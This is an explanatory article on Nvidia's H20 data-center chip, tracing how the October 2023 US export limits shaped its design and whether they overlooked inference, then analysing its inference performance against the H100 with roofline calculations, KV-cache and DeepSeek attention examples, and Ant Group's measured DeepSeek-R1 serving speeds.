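# The Nvidia H20 and the dispute over selling inference chips to China

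## Background: training, inference and US export licenses

The H20 is a data-center chip for artificial intelligence (AI) that the American chip designer Nvidia made for customers in China. It belongs to the same generation as the H100, Nvidia's 2022 flagship, which US export rules keep out of the Chinese market. To meet the limits that the US government set in October 2023, Nvidia cut the H20's computing power to about 15 percent of the H100's but slightly improved its memory. The resulting chip is poor at training AI models but good at running finished ones, a distinction central to the dispute over its sale to China. The US government halted exports of the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision three months later, as Becher reported in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China, Clearing Nvidia and AMD* (2025). The Chinese government discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

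### Training and inference

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. The computer multiplies these weights with a numerical version of the text. To train the model, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through it, has it predict each next piece of text, and adjusts the weights slightly after every batch to improve the predictions. This first and longest stage of training is called pre-training. Inference is running the finished model on new text, such as a user's question about what to cook with cold rice and two eggs. A developer trains a given model once, at great expense, and then runs it for every question from every user for as long as the model stays in service.

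Training and inference both consist mainly of multiplying and adding, and one chip can do both. On its product page, Nvidia advertises the H100 for both jobs, with up to four times the training speed of the previous generation and up to thirty times the inference speed. But the two jobs make different demands on the chip. The processor does the arithmetic, while the model's weights are stored beside it in stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and must be moved to the processor before it can use them. A chip's speed therefore depends on both its computing power and its memory bandwidth. Computing power is the number of arithmetic operations the chip performs per second, measured in teraflop/s, or trillions of operations per second. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data it can read from memory per second, measured in terabytes per second (TB/s). Whichever is too slow for a given job limits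 how fast the chip can do it, and part of the other's capacity goes unused.

In training, the text already exists, so the chip can process thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) at once and use each weight it fetches from memory for all of them. It then runs the calculation backward to find which way to adjust each weight, which takes even more arithmetic. Because the chip does so much computation for each fetch from memory, computing power usually determines how long training takes.

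A language model writes its answer, such as a recipe, one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. The model cannot choose the word after "fry the" until it has written "fry the". For every token, the chip has to read the weights from memory again, and it performs only a few operations with each weight, so most of its arithmetic units are idle. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) accordingly treats text generation as limited far more by memory than by arithmetic.

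An H20, with a memory bandwidth of 4.0 TB/s, needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read once through model weights that fill 70 gigabytes, while an H100, at 3.35 TB/s, needs about 21. If the chip serves a single user and reads all the weights for each token, an H20 can write at most about 57 tokens per second and an H100 about 48. More computing power would not raise either limit. The H20 also has more memory. After loading those weights, it has 26 gigabytes left, compared with 10 on an H100, and this space must hold the intermediate results that the chip stores for each conversation.

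Inference also depends on how fast the chip can do arithmetic. The user's prompt, unlike the answer, is available in full from the start, so the chip can process all of it together, much as in training, and a long document requires a lot of arithmetic. A commercial service also answers many users at once and uses each reading of the weights for all of them, which makes its speed depend less on memory and more on arithmetic. The size of this effect depends on the chip. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026), a study of how to set up models on the H20, finds that memory still limits how fast the chip writes answers at realistic numbers of simultaneous users, while its weak arithmetic limits how fast it processes prompts.

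### The H20 beside the H100

| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| Computing power (16-bit) | 148 teraflop/s | about 989 teraflop/s |

The H100's memory figures are from Nvidia and are for the version used in large servers. The H20's bandwidth and computing power appear in *How Much Parallelism Is "Free"?* (2026), whose experiments ran on the H20. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives the same two numbers and the H20's 96 gigabytes of memory.

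Several computing-power figures are in circulation for each chip, and they do not all measure the same thing. Some are for 16-bit numbers and others for 8-bit numbers, which are shorter and less precise but which these chips process twice as fast. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) gives the H20's 8-bit rate, 296 teraflop/s, so its 16-bit rate is 148. Nvidia's product page lists 1,979 teraflop/s at 16 bits for the H100, but this assumes that the chip can skip half of the entries in a suitably prepared table of weights. Without that shortcut, the rate is half as high. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) calculates the lower figure from the H100's 132 processing units, each of which performs 4,096 operations per clock cycle at 1.83 billion cycles per second, for a total of 989 trillion operations per second (989 teraflop/s).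 The like-for-like 16-bit comparison is therefore 148 against 989. Comparing 296 with 989 doubles the H20's relative strength, while comparing 148 with 1,979 halves it.

On comparable figures, the H20 has 20 percent more memory than the H100, about 19 percent more bandwidth and 85 percent less computing power. When computing power limits a job, matching one H100 takes between six and seven H20s, even before any losses from splitting the work among them. The H20 should outperform the H100 when bandwidth is the limit. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* that the H20 had an advantage of more than 20 percent over the H100 in running language models. They wrote in November 2023, before the chip had gone into mass production, so their figure is weak evidence of its performance in daily service. It is consistent with the specifications,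 though, because the extra bandwidth alone would account for nearly all of the advantage.

### Export licenses and the Bureau of Industry and Security

Most goods can leave the United States without government permission, but some require an export license, which the National Law Review defines as an official authorization to export, re-export or transfer an item that cannot otherwise move freely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Department of Commerce, grants or refuses licenses for AI chips. It also writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which the International Trade Administration says mainly cover "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses. AI chips clearly fit this description, since a server that suggests recipes could also sort satellite photographs for an army.

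BIS can require a license because of what the item is, how the buyer intends to use it, or who the buyer is. It can do so through a public rule or through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a license for certain goods. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes Nvidia's chips, but this matters little because US rules also cover advanced chips from foreign factories that use American equipment. Nearly every factory capable of making such chips uses it.

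Whether a license requirement amounts to a ban depends on the standard BIS uses to judge applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless there is a strong reason to approve. Under case-by-case review, it decides each application on its merits. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) examined how the October 2023 rules would apply to exports of an H100. It concluded that BIS would probably refuse a license to ship one to China or to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, but would probably approve one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud. An application for a German subsidiary of Tencent, another Chinese company, would get case-by-case review.

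The review standard also affects whether companies apply. In January 2026, BIS moved a group of chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It estimated in the Federal Register (2026) that the change would bring 100 more applications a year, since companies are more likely to apply when they don't expect to be refused. Counting only refusals therefore understates how many exports a presumption of denial prevents.

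### Why the United States restricts AI chips for China

The controls began on October 7, 2022. In a press release that day, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security argued that China used advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons, including weapons of mass destruction; to make its military planning and logistics faster and more accurate; to develop autonomous military systems; and to commit human rights abuses. Thea Rozman Kendler, then the assistant secretary responsible for export administration, added that China sought to lead the world in AI by 2030 and was using its computing capabilities to monitor its own citizens. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), leaders in both the United States and China see chips and AI as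 critical to future economic competitiveness as well as national security.

Chips are a practical target for export controls because they have to be manufactured and physically shipped, and very few companies can make the best ones. Research papers and software are harder to control because they can be sent abroad instantly.

Nvidia designed chips for China that stayed just within the 2022 limits. BIS concluded that these chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", so it rewrote the limits on October 17, 2023. According to CSET, BIS now said it was specifically concerned about chips that can train "frontier" models, the most capable models of their day, which have the greatest potential in advanced warfare. Nvidia designed the H20 in response to the new limits.

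US policy has since both tightened and loosened. Law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) describes a long-term tightening that has proceeded "in fits and starts". A large step toward loosening was the decision to open exports to China of the H200, a chip with the H100's full computing power and larger, faster memory. The Congressional Research Service (2026) cites press reports of that decision from December 8, 2025, and the January rule on case-by-case review followed. By November 2026, though, Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of this generation to China, according to its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

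The main dates:

- **October 7, 2022:** BIS announces the first broad controls on AI chips for China.
- **October 17, 2023:** BIS tightens the controls.
- **February 2024:** Nvidia begins to take orders for the H20.
- **April 2025:** The United States halts H20 exports to China.
- **July 2025:** The United States permits them again.
- **December 8, 2025:** News breaks that the United States will allow H200 exports to China.
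- **January 15, 2026:** Case-by-case review begins for the H200 and weaker chips.
- **November 19, 2026:** A US rule on remote access to AI chips takes effect.

### The question

If rules stop the chips that train models but allow the chips that run them, do the rules still do their work?

How much the H20 undermines the export controls depends on what the controls are meant to prevent, and the US government has not always described that in the same way. Nearly everything on the October 2022 list is a use of AI models. An army that plans its supply lines with a model, or a police force that searches camera footage with one, is running the model, which is inference. If the purpose is to hinder such uses, a chip that does inference at least as well as the H100 leaves a large gap in the controls. The October 2023 reasoning concerned the making of frontier models, and by that measure the H20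 looks much less troubling. Descriptions of the purpose still differ. In the week of the November 2026 remote-access rule, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) presented the rule as a step to keep China from training its best models on US chips, while Morrison Foerster described the controls since 2022 as an effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies need to "develop and deploy" such models.

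The H20 matters even to someone concerned only with training. A buyer with enough money can make up for weak chips by buying many of them, and CSET suspected that this possibility worried US officials when they rewrote the limits in 2023. Some newer training methods also have the model generate huge numbers of trial answers and learn from the better ones, and the H20 is good at generating answers. A country can also run models it didn't train, because developers have put the weights of many strong models online for anyone to download.

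## How the 2023 limits shaped the H20

US export rules restrict AI chips based on performance figures, not by name, so a chip designer can calculate in advance whether a product will need a license and adjust the design until it does not. Nvidia did this for China with the A800 and H800 after the October 2022 rule, and again with the H20 after the October 2023 rule.

### The 2022 limits and the chips with slower links

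The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created an export category for advanced chips, 3A090. A chip fell into it only if it met two conditions. Its computing power, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, had to be at least 4,800, which a chip reaches at 600 trillion 8-bit operations or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, counting both directions. Exporting such a chip to China required a license, which the bureau would usually refuse.

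Link speed matters most in training. When thousands of chips train one model, each calculates adjustments to the weights from its own share of the text. The chips must then combine their results before continuing, so slow links leave them idle. A chip that runs a small model by itself hardly uses its links.

A chip had to meet both conditions to be restricted, so Nvidia kept the computing power of its flagships and slowed the links to less than 600 gigabytes per second. This produced the A800, based on the A100, and the H800, based on the H100, which had succeeded the A100 as Nvidia's flagship. Fierce Sensors' *Nvidia skirts latest US export rules with new GPUs* describes them as legal alternatives to the two banned chips. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the H800 a slightly modified H100 and estimates that it was on the market for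 nearly seven months before the United States blocked it. By then Chinese companies had stockpiled it, according to *Ban the H20*, Somala's guest essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk.

The slower links turned out to be too small a handicap in training to satisfy BIS, which replaced the limits a year later.

### The formulas of October 2023

In the new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) dropped the link-speed test and defined category 3A090 by two quantities:

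- Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length
- Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Chip companies count this as two operations on their datasheets, which is why the formula includes a 2. TPP is therefore the datasheet speed times the bit length. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. The designer must use the speed at which the chip processes ordinary tables of weights, without skipping half the entries.

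The applicable die area is the area of the silicon that does the computing, in square millimeters. It includes only silicon with non-planar transistors, which CSET says factories typically use at the 16-nanometer generation and later.

BIS added density to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips to match the power of a restricted one. According to CSET, officials probably wanted to lower the computing-power limit from 4,800 to 1,600, but that alone would also have restricted discontinued datacenter chips and consumer gaming chips. Density separates new designs from old ones because a newer chip usually does more arithmetic in the same area. Mounting several weak chips on one circuit board doesn't avoid the limits, because they apply to the board as a whole.

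For datacenter chips, the limits were:

| Category | TPP | Performance density | Requirement for export to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | License, with a presumption of denial |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |

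For chips in 3A090.b, BIS had 25 days to review the exporter's notice and could require a license for the sale. A datacenter chip outside all four rows needed neither the license nor the notice.

### Calculating the H20

The H20 performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 296 × 8, or 2,368. The 16-bit figure gives the same answer (148 × 16). The H100's die measures about 814 square millimeters, and the H20 uses a cut-down version of the same die.

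| | H20 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second | 296 trillion | 1,979 trillion |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 |
| Die area | about 814 mm² | about 814 mm² |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 |

The H100 exceeds both limits of 3A090.a by a factor of about 3.3. The H20 falls below the 3A090.b threshold by 32 points of TPP, or 1.3 percent. Patel and colleagues described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" in an early account of the chip, published in their newsletter SemiAnalysis in November 2023.

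A chip of this size reaches the computing-power limit, a TPP of 2,400, before it reaches the density limit of 3.2, which on 814 square millimeters corresponds to a TPP of about 2,605. To go beyond 2,400 and still stay out of 3A090.b, Nvidia would have had to keep the density below 1.6. That would have required more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon, nearly twice the area of the H100's die.

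The density limit ruled out a smaller, cheaper chip with the same computing power. At a TPP of 2,368, any die of 740 square millimeters or less has a density of at least 3.2 and falls into 3A090.b. The H20 therefore needs a die larger than 740 square millimeters, even though it does little arithmetic for that size. Above 740, the exact size hardly affects the result. A large die lowers the density even if part of it is unused, because the definition counts the whole area, including any parts the designer has disabled.

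Nvidia disabled much of the chip's computing capacity. Wccftech reported that the H20 has 41 percent fewer cores than the H100. If the remaining cores ran at full strength, the TPP would still be above 9,000. To reach 2,368, Nvidia must also have cut each remaining core's matrix performance by roughly three quarters. Patel and colleagues reported that Nvidia had product samples by November 9, 2023, only 23 days after BIS announced the limits. That is far too little time to develop a new processor, but plausibly enough to produce a restricted version of an existing one.

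### What the limits leave out

Neither formula includes memory size, memory bandwidth or link speed. High-bandwidth memory affects neither TPP nor density. CSET reports that Assistant Secretary Kendler clarified in a briefing on November 6, 2023, that caches on the processor count toward the die area but separate memory stacks do not.

The 2022 rule had not limited memory either. Its link-speed test expressly excluded traffic between the chip and volatile memory, which includes high-bandwidth memory. If BIS had counted that traffic, the H100's memory bandwidth of 3,350 gigabytes per second would alone have been more than five times the limit of 600.

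Nvidia therefore had to reduce computing power but could keep, or even improve, everything else. The H20 has about eight times as much memory bandwidth per arithmetic operation as the H100. Without the limits, a designer probably wouldn't choose that balance for a general-purpose AI chip, because it pairs so much expensive memory with so little computing power. Under the limits, though, improving the memory was the obvious way to make the chip more valuable, and text generation benefits most from it. Nvidia also had no reason to slow the links between chips, as it had with the H800. Fast links let several chips share a model too large for one of them, which helps with both inference and training.

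IFP points out that the H20 still belonged to a lower category of regulated chips, which exporters could not send to China for use in a supercomputer. This restriction became important in 2025.

### Was inference overlooked or permitted?

Critics of the H20 often call it a loophole. Patel and colleagues wrote that they had believed the new rule closed "every single loophole conceivable" until they learned of Nvidia's new chips. Somala also uses the word, and argues that the controls focus on training and "overlook" the growing importance of inference. "Loophole" can mean that officials failed to see what they were allowing, or only that a company made full use of what they allowed. The 2023 rule and officials' statements in the following weeks help show which meaning fits the H20.

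The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tied the new limits closely to training. It said their purpose was to ensure control of chips for "AI training", and it asked the public how to narrow them to chips that would raise concerns about training large-scale AI systems. It also invited proposals for hardware that could earn an exemption. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could communicate freely within a group, but the group could send or receive no more than one gigabyte per second. Such a group could train small or medium models but would be very hard to combine with others to train a large one. It could still run large models for a great many users, because questions and answers are short texts that need little bandwidth. BIS was thus willing to consider exempting even H100-class chips, in groups of 256, provided that nobody could use them for the largest training jobs. It probably would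 not have suggested this if it had been determined to limit inference.

BIS set the limits with training in mind, but other passages in the rule suggest that it was also concerned about inference. BIS wrote that China sought advanced chips for the "development and deployment" of AI models it could use to surpass the US military. The uses BIS feared included automatic target recognition and better battlefield awareness, which depend on inference.

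The drafters knew that powerful AI chips typically have high-bandwidth memory. In the same rule, they told chip factories to treat it as a warning sign if a Chinese customer ordered a chip with this memory and more than 50 billion transistors. But they used memory only to help factories recognize suspicious orders. The warning sign is weaker evidence than the proposed exemption, because the drafters could have known that AI chips contain this memory without having thought about how much it helps inference.

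*Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the 2022 and 2023 controls as restricting chips for both training and inference. This corrects the claim that the rules ignored inference. The H100 and its successors excel at both, and China lost legal access to them. The controls also hold the H20 back in some parts of inference that depend on computing power, such as reading a long prompt, but they do not restrict the part that depends on memory.

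IFP offers a different explanation for the gap, which is that the 2023 limits were reasonable when BIS wrote them but have since gone out of date. Inference played little part in developing frontier models at the time. Developers have since begun to use it to produce training data, carry out reinforcement learning and let a model reason at length before it answers. This explanation is persuasive if the aim is to slow the development of frontier models. It does not explain why BIS left room for the military uses on its own list, which depended on inference as much in 2023 as they do now.

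Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, gave conflicting signals after Nvidia's plans became public. On December 2, 2023, she criticized the company for its earlier China chips. If a company redesigned a chip around a "cut line" in a way that let China "do AI", she said, "I'm going to control it the very next day", as Martin reported in *‘We cannot let China get these chips’* (2023). Taken literally, this described the H20. Nine days later she told Reuters that Nvidia "can, will and should sell AI chips to China" because most of them would serve commercial purposes, but not the chips with the highest processing power, which would enable China to train frontier models. She had spoken to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a week earlier, and her department was working with the company, according to Cyprus Mail's *US in talks with Nvidia about AI chip sales to China* (2023), which carried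 the interview.

Raimondo's two statements are compatible if by doing AI she meant training frontier models, but that is a generous reading of the first statement. The second is the better guide to policy because it matches what the department did. It also suggests some intent to allow inference, since companies that use AI commercially mostly run models and seldom train their own frontier models.

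The department knew about the H20 when it held back. Patel and colleagues had already reported that the chip would outperform the H100 at running language models. On the day of the Reuters interview, Raimondo told Bloomberg that her department was examining Nvidia's three new China chips and looked at "every spec of every new chip", according to Caixin's *U.S. Is Looking Into AI Chips Nvidia Makes for China, Raimondo Says* (2023). BIS was accepting public comments on the limits until December 18 and could still have amended them.

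"Loophole" is therefore a fair word for how Nvidia used the limits, though it is misleading if it implies that the government didn't know. Officials may well have underestimated inference when they drafted the rule in 2023, but by that December the Commerce Department was examining Nvidia's new chips, and it did not change the limits to stop them. Nvidia began taking orders for the H20 in February 2024, and the United States did not halt exports until April 2025.

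## What the H20 does when it runs a model

Patel and colleagues claimed early on that the H20 runs language models more than 20 percent faster than the H100. That is right for some uses and far off for others. In a busy service running one of DeepSeek's large models, the H100 is about three times as fast as the H20. Much of the difference comes from how the two phases of inference, prefill and decode, use a chip.

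### Prefill and decode

A request begins with a prompt, which may be a single line or a whole book. The serving software splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers. In prefill, the chip passes all these lists through the model together.

The model has several dozen layers, each with two parts. The attention part combines each token with the tokens before it, so that "it" at the end of a recipe can take on the meaning of "the rice" at the beginning. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately and usually contains most of the model's weights. While computing attention, the chip produces two short lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value, and keeps them in memory as the KV cache for use with later tokens. At the end of prefill, the chip has the first token of the answer.

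Decode produces the rest of the answer. In each pass, the chip runs only the newest token through every layer. It reads the keys and values of all earlier tokens from the KV cache instead of recomputing them, and adds the new token's keys and values to the cache. Each pass produces one token, so an answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes.

Users wait for the first word while prefill runs, and then the text appears as fast as decode generates it. A common target for decode is 50 milliseconds per token, or 20 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read.

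### Bandwidth and arithmetic

During each pass, the chip reads data from memory and does arithmetic on the data that has already arrived. Because these activities overlap, the pass takes about as long as the slower of them:

- Memory time = bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth
- Arithmetic time = operations ÷ operations per second
- Time for the pass = the longer of the two

Engineers call this the roofline model. It assumes perfect overlap and no other delays, so it gives a lower limit on the time, and real systems are slower.

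A "dense" model uses every weight for every token. If it has 70 billion weights stored as 8-bit numbers, each weight fills one byte, so the chip reads 70 gigabytes per pass. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 140 billion operations per token. For now, these figures leave out the KV cache, which adds to both.

For a single user, the H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the weights and about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic, while the H100 takes 20.9 milliseconds and less than a tenth of a millisecond. Because reading the weights takes far longer than the arithmetic, the H20's 19 percent advantage in bandwidth makes it 19 percent faster, often quoted as 20 percent.

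When a service groups many requests into a batch, the memory time stays the same, but the arithmetic time grows with every request.

| Simultaneous requests | H20, time per pass | H100, time per pass | H20, tokens per second | H100, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms | 57 | 48 |
| 37 | 17.5 ms | 20.9 ms | 2,110 | 1,770 |
| 44 | 20.8 ms | 20.9 ms | 2,110 | 2,110 |
| 100 | 47.3 ms | 20.9 ms | 2,110 | 4,790 |
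| 295 | 139.5 ms | 20.9 ms | 2,110 | 14,100 |

At about 37 requests, the H20 spends as long on arithmetic as on reading from memory. Adding more requests slows each user's response without producing more tokens in total. The H100 matches the H20's total output at about 44 requests, and its output keeps rising until about 295, where it produces 6.7 times as many tokens.

The same limits can be calculated from the chips' specifications alone. *Think Before You Grid-Search* calculates that an H20 can perform 74 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and an H100 can perform 590. In this example, each request needs two operations per byte of weights, so the limits are half those numbers, or 37 requests for the H20 and 295 for the H100.

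Prefill is far beyond both limits. A 10,000-token prompt requires 1,400 trillion operations, not counting attention. This takes the H20 about 4.7 seconds and the H100 about 0.7.

Which chip finishes a request first therefore depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer. For a single user, the H20 takes 3.4 milliseconds less than the H100 to write each token and 0.4 milliseconds more to read each one, so it finishes first if the prompt is less than about eight times as long as the answer. For a 100-token question with a 500-token answer, the H20 takes 8.8 seconds and the H100 takes 10.5. For a 500-token summary of a 10,000-token report, the H20 takes 13.5 seconds and the H100 takes 11.2.

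A company that owns several kinds of chips can avoid part of this weakness by running prefill on chips with more computing power and using its H20s only for decode. Many large services now run the two stages on separate groups of chips and send the KV cache from one group to the other.

### The KV cache and long conversations

Requests in a batch share the model's weights, but each has its own KV cache. *MegaScale-Infer* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese technology company ByteDance and Peking University, points out that the chip must read each request's cache on every pass, so a larger batch does not reduce the amount of cache data read per request.

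*Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a paper by the Chinese AI company StepFun, reports that the cache of Qwen3 32B, a dense model from Alibaba, takes up 1.07 gigabytes after about 8,000 tokens and 4.29 gigabytes after about 32,000. At the shorter length, the chip reads all 1.07 gigabytes for each new token and performs 17.2 billion operations on that data, or 16 operations per byte. This is well below 74 operations per byte, the point at which the H20's arithmetic speed becomes the limit. With this kind of attention, longer conversations add mostly memory work, which favors the H20.

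The cache also takes up memory. If the 70-billion-weight model needs as much cache per token as Qwen3 32B, one H20 has room for 24 conversations of 8,000 tokens after loading the weights, and one H100 has room for nine. With their memory full, the H20 could produce about 1,000 tokens per second and the H100 about 380. The H20's lead would then be far more than 20 percent, almost entirely because of its larger memory.

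This advantage disappears when the model runs on more chips. Eight chips of either kind can hold hundreds of such conversations, because the weights fill only about a tenth of the memory. The same calculation gives about 15,000 tokens per second for the H20s and 22,000 for the H100s, because the H20s reach the limit of their computing speed before they fill their memory. A comparison on a single chip can therefore favor the H20 even though the H100 would be faster in a larger installation.

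### DeepSeek's compressed attention

Each layer runs attention many times in parallel, in units called heads. Many models save memory through grouped-query attention, in which a group of heads shares one key and one value. DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind some of the most widely used open models, goes further by storing one compressed list of numbers per token in each layer. In DeepSeek-V3, all 128 heads in a layer use that list. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), this method reduces the KV cache by up to 93.3 percent.

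The chip now reads very little, but each of the 128 heads still does its own arithmetic on what it reads. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) describes the same exchange of memory traffic for additional arithmetic. StepFun's figures show how large it is. The times in this table follow from them and from the chips' specifications, for one new token after about 8,000 tokens of conversation:

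| | Qwen3 32B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| KV cache read | 1.07 GB | 0.29 GB |
| Operations for attention | 17 billion | 147 billion |
| Operations per byte | 16 | about 510 |
| Time on an H20 | 0.27 ms | 0.50 ms |
| Time on an H100 | 0.32 ms | 0.09 ms |

DeepSeek's attention needs about 510 operations per byte, far above the H20's limit of 74 but below the H100's 590. The compression makes attention nearly four times faster on the H100. On the H20, attention takes longer than it does for Qwen3, even though the chip reads only about a quarter as much data.

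*GQLA* (Meng and Pan, 2026) measured the speed of both kinds of attention on the H800, which has the same computing power and memory bandwidth as the H100, and on the H20-3e, a version of the H20 with 141 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4.8 TB/s. The tests used 16-bit numbers and 128 simultaneous requests of 8,192 tokens each. The H20-3e was 1.35 times as fast as the H800 at grouped-query attention, slightly less than its bandwidth advantage of 1.43. The H800 was 5.5 times as fast as the H20-3e at DeepSeek's compressed attention, exactly as the roofline model predicts.

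The prediction failed in another of Meng and Pan's tests, which simulated one chip's share of the work when eight chips divide the attention heads among themselves. The H800 remained 3.3 times as fast as the H20-3e. The H20-3e should have regained its lead, because each chip still reads the whole compressed cache but does only an eighth of the arithmetic, which should make memory the limit again. Meng and Pan attribute gaps between their predictions and measurements partly to the efficiency of the program code, so better software may reduce this disadvantage.

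Longer conversations make arithmetic more of a limit on the H20, because attention becomes a larger share of the total work. Somala argues that DeepSeek's method makes short and medium-length contexts depend more on arithmetic, while very long ones remain limited by memory. StepFun's figures don't support this for the H20. From 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, both the operations and the bytes increase fourfold, so the ratio stays at about 510 operations per byte. Somala's claim is more plausible for the H100, whose limit is above 510.

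The best chip therefore depends on the model's design. StepFun compared the cost of decode on a list of chips that included the H800 and the H20. In theory, the H20 was cheapest for Qwen3's 235-billion-parameter model and the H800 was cheapest for DeepSeek-V3.

Developers can also adapt a model to the chip. Meng and Pan converted DeepSeek-V3.1 so that the same weights could run with either compressed or grouped attention. On a server with eight H20-3e chips, grouped attention produced 22 to 35 percent more tokens per second at equal batch sizes. The converted model's average score on eight standard tests was almost unchanged (77.79 percent, compared with 77.84 before), but it became clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

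### Models made of experts

DeepSeek's models also suit the H20 because they are mixture-of-experts models, in which the feed-forward part of most layers consists of many separate blocks of weights called experts. For each token, the model selects eight of 256 experts in each of these layers. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters (weights) but uses only 37 billion for any one token.

Different requests select different experts. *Think Before You Grid-Search* calculates that with 64 simultaneous requests, the chips have to read about 87 percent of the experts on each pass, but they use each one for only a few tokens. They therefore do much less arithmetic per byte than with a dense model. If we count only the weights, the number of requests at which the H20 runs short of arithmetic capacity rises from 37 to about 670. The compressed attention lowers that limit to about 225 requests for the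 whole group of chips when conversations are 8,000 tokens long.

Whether a service reaches the arithmetic limit depends on how it distributes the work. *Think Before You Grid-Search* models DeepSeek-V3.2 on 16 H20s. If the service splits the attention heads across the chips, each chip needs a full copy of every user's compressed cache, and memory fills at about 70 conversations, before arithmetic becomes the limit. If each chip instead handles the attention for its own users, the group can hold about 644 conversations. Extending the study's figures to that number gives about 20 milliseconds of reading and 30 milliseconds of arithmetic per pass. The study's finding that memory limits decode on the H20 therefore holds for smaller loads, but arithmetic would limit a full cluster that divides attention by user.

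The study's results are calculations. They suggest that, for a single user, the bottleneck is the delay in communication between chips, which the simple rule omits. When 16 chips split every layer, they must exchange results 122 times for each token. The delays total 4 milliseconds, while reading the weights takes only 0.6 milliseconds. Neither more bandwidth nor more computing power would help much in that case.

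### Fitting a 671-billion-parameter model into one server

AI servers typically contain eight chips. Eight H20s have 768 gigabytes of memory, and eight H100s have 640. DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 each take up about 671 gigabytes when stored in 8-bit numbers. Either model therefore fits in one H20 server, with about 97 gigabytes to spare, but not in one H100 server.

An operator with H100s needs a second server and must send data between the two over a network that is slower than the links inside a server. Those links run at 900 gigabytes per second on the H20, compared with 400 on the H800.

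The H20's advantage depends on the 8-bit format. DeepSeek released R1 in that format, but others have produced 4-bit versions, which take up roughly half the space. *DeepSeek R1*, from the documentation of the serving program SGLang, lists eight H20s or eight H100s as suitable for such versions. Even with the 8-bit version, the 97 gigabytes left on eight H20s after loading the weights, about 12 per chip, have to hold the KV caches and everything else the software needs. A service with many users will spread the model over more chips anyway.

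### Measured speeds with DeepSeek-R1

Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, has published the most detailed test of the H20 in daily use. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company runs DeepSeek-R1 on the 96-gigabyte H20. The test used one server with eight chips for prefill and two servers with 16 chips for decode. With prompts of 4,096 tokens, each prefill server processed 16,500 tokens per second and each decode server generated 5,700.

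The roofline model gives an upper limit on prefill speed. R1 uses 37 billion weights per token, which means 74 billion operations, and eight H20s can perform 2,368 trillion operations per second. They could therefore read at most 32,000 tokens per second. Ant Group reached about half of that, even though its chips also had to compute attention and exchange data. Its software evidently made good use of the H20's limited computing power.

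For decode, the company offers three levels of service, with different limits on the time per token:

| Time per token | Requests per chip | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| under 30 ms | 12 | 423 |
| under 50 ms | 32 | 675 |
| under 70 ms | 48 | 714 |

The figure of 5,700 tokens per server is for the slowest level. Increasing the number of requests from 32 to 48 raises output by only 6 percent, because the chip is close to its limits. Zhang and colleagues attribute the small gain to both computation and communication between chips.

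Their experiments with speculative decoding show more directly that the H20 can run short of arithmetic capacity. In this method, a small auxiliary model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all of them in one pass. Checking more guesses takes more arithmetic but hardly any extra reading of weights. Longer guesses raised the speed from 43 to 52 tokens per second with one request per chip, when the H20 had spare arithmetic capacity, but reduced it from 675 to 554 with 32 requests, when it had none.

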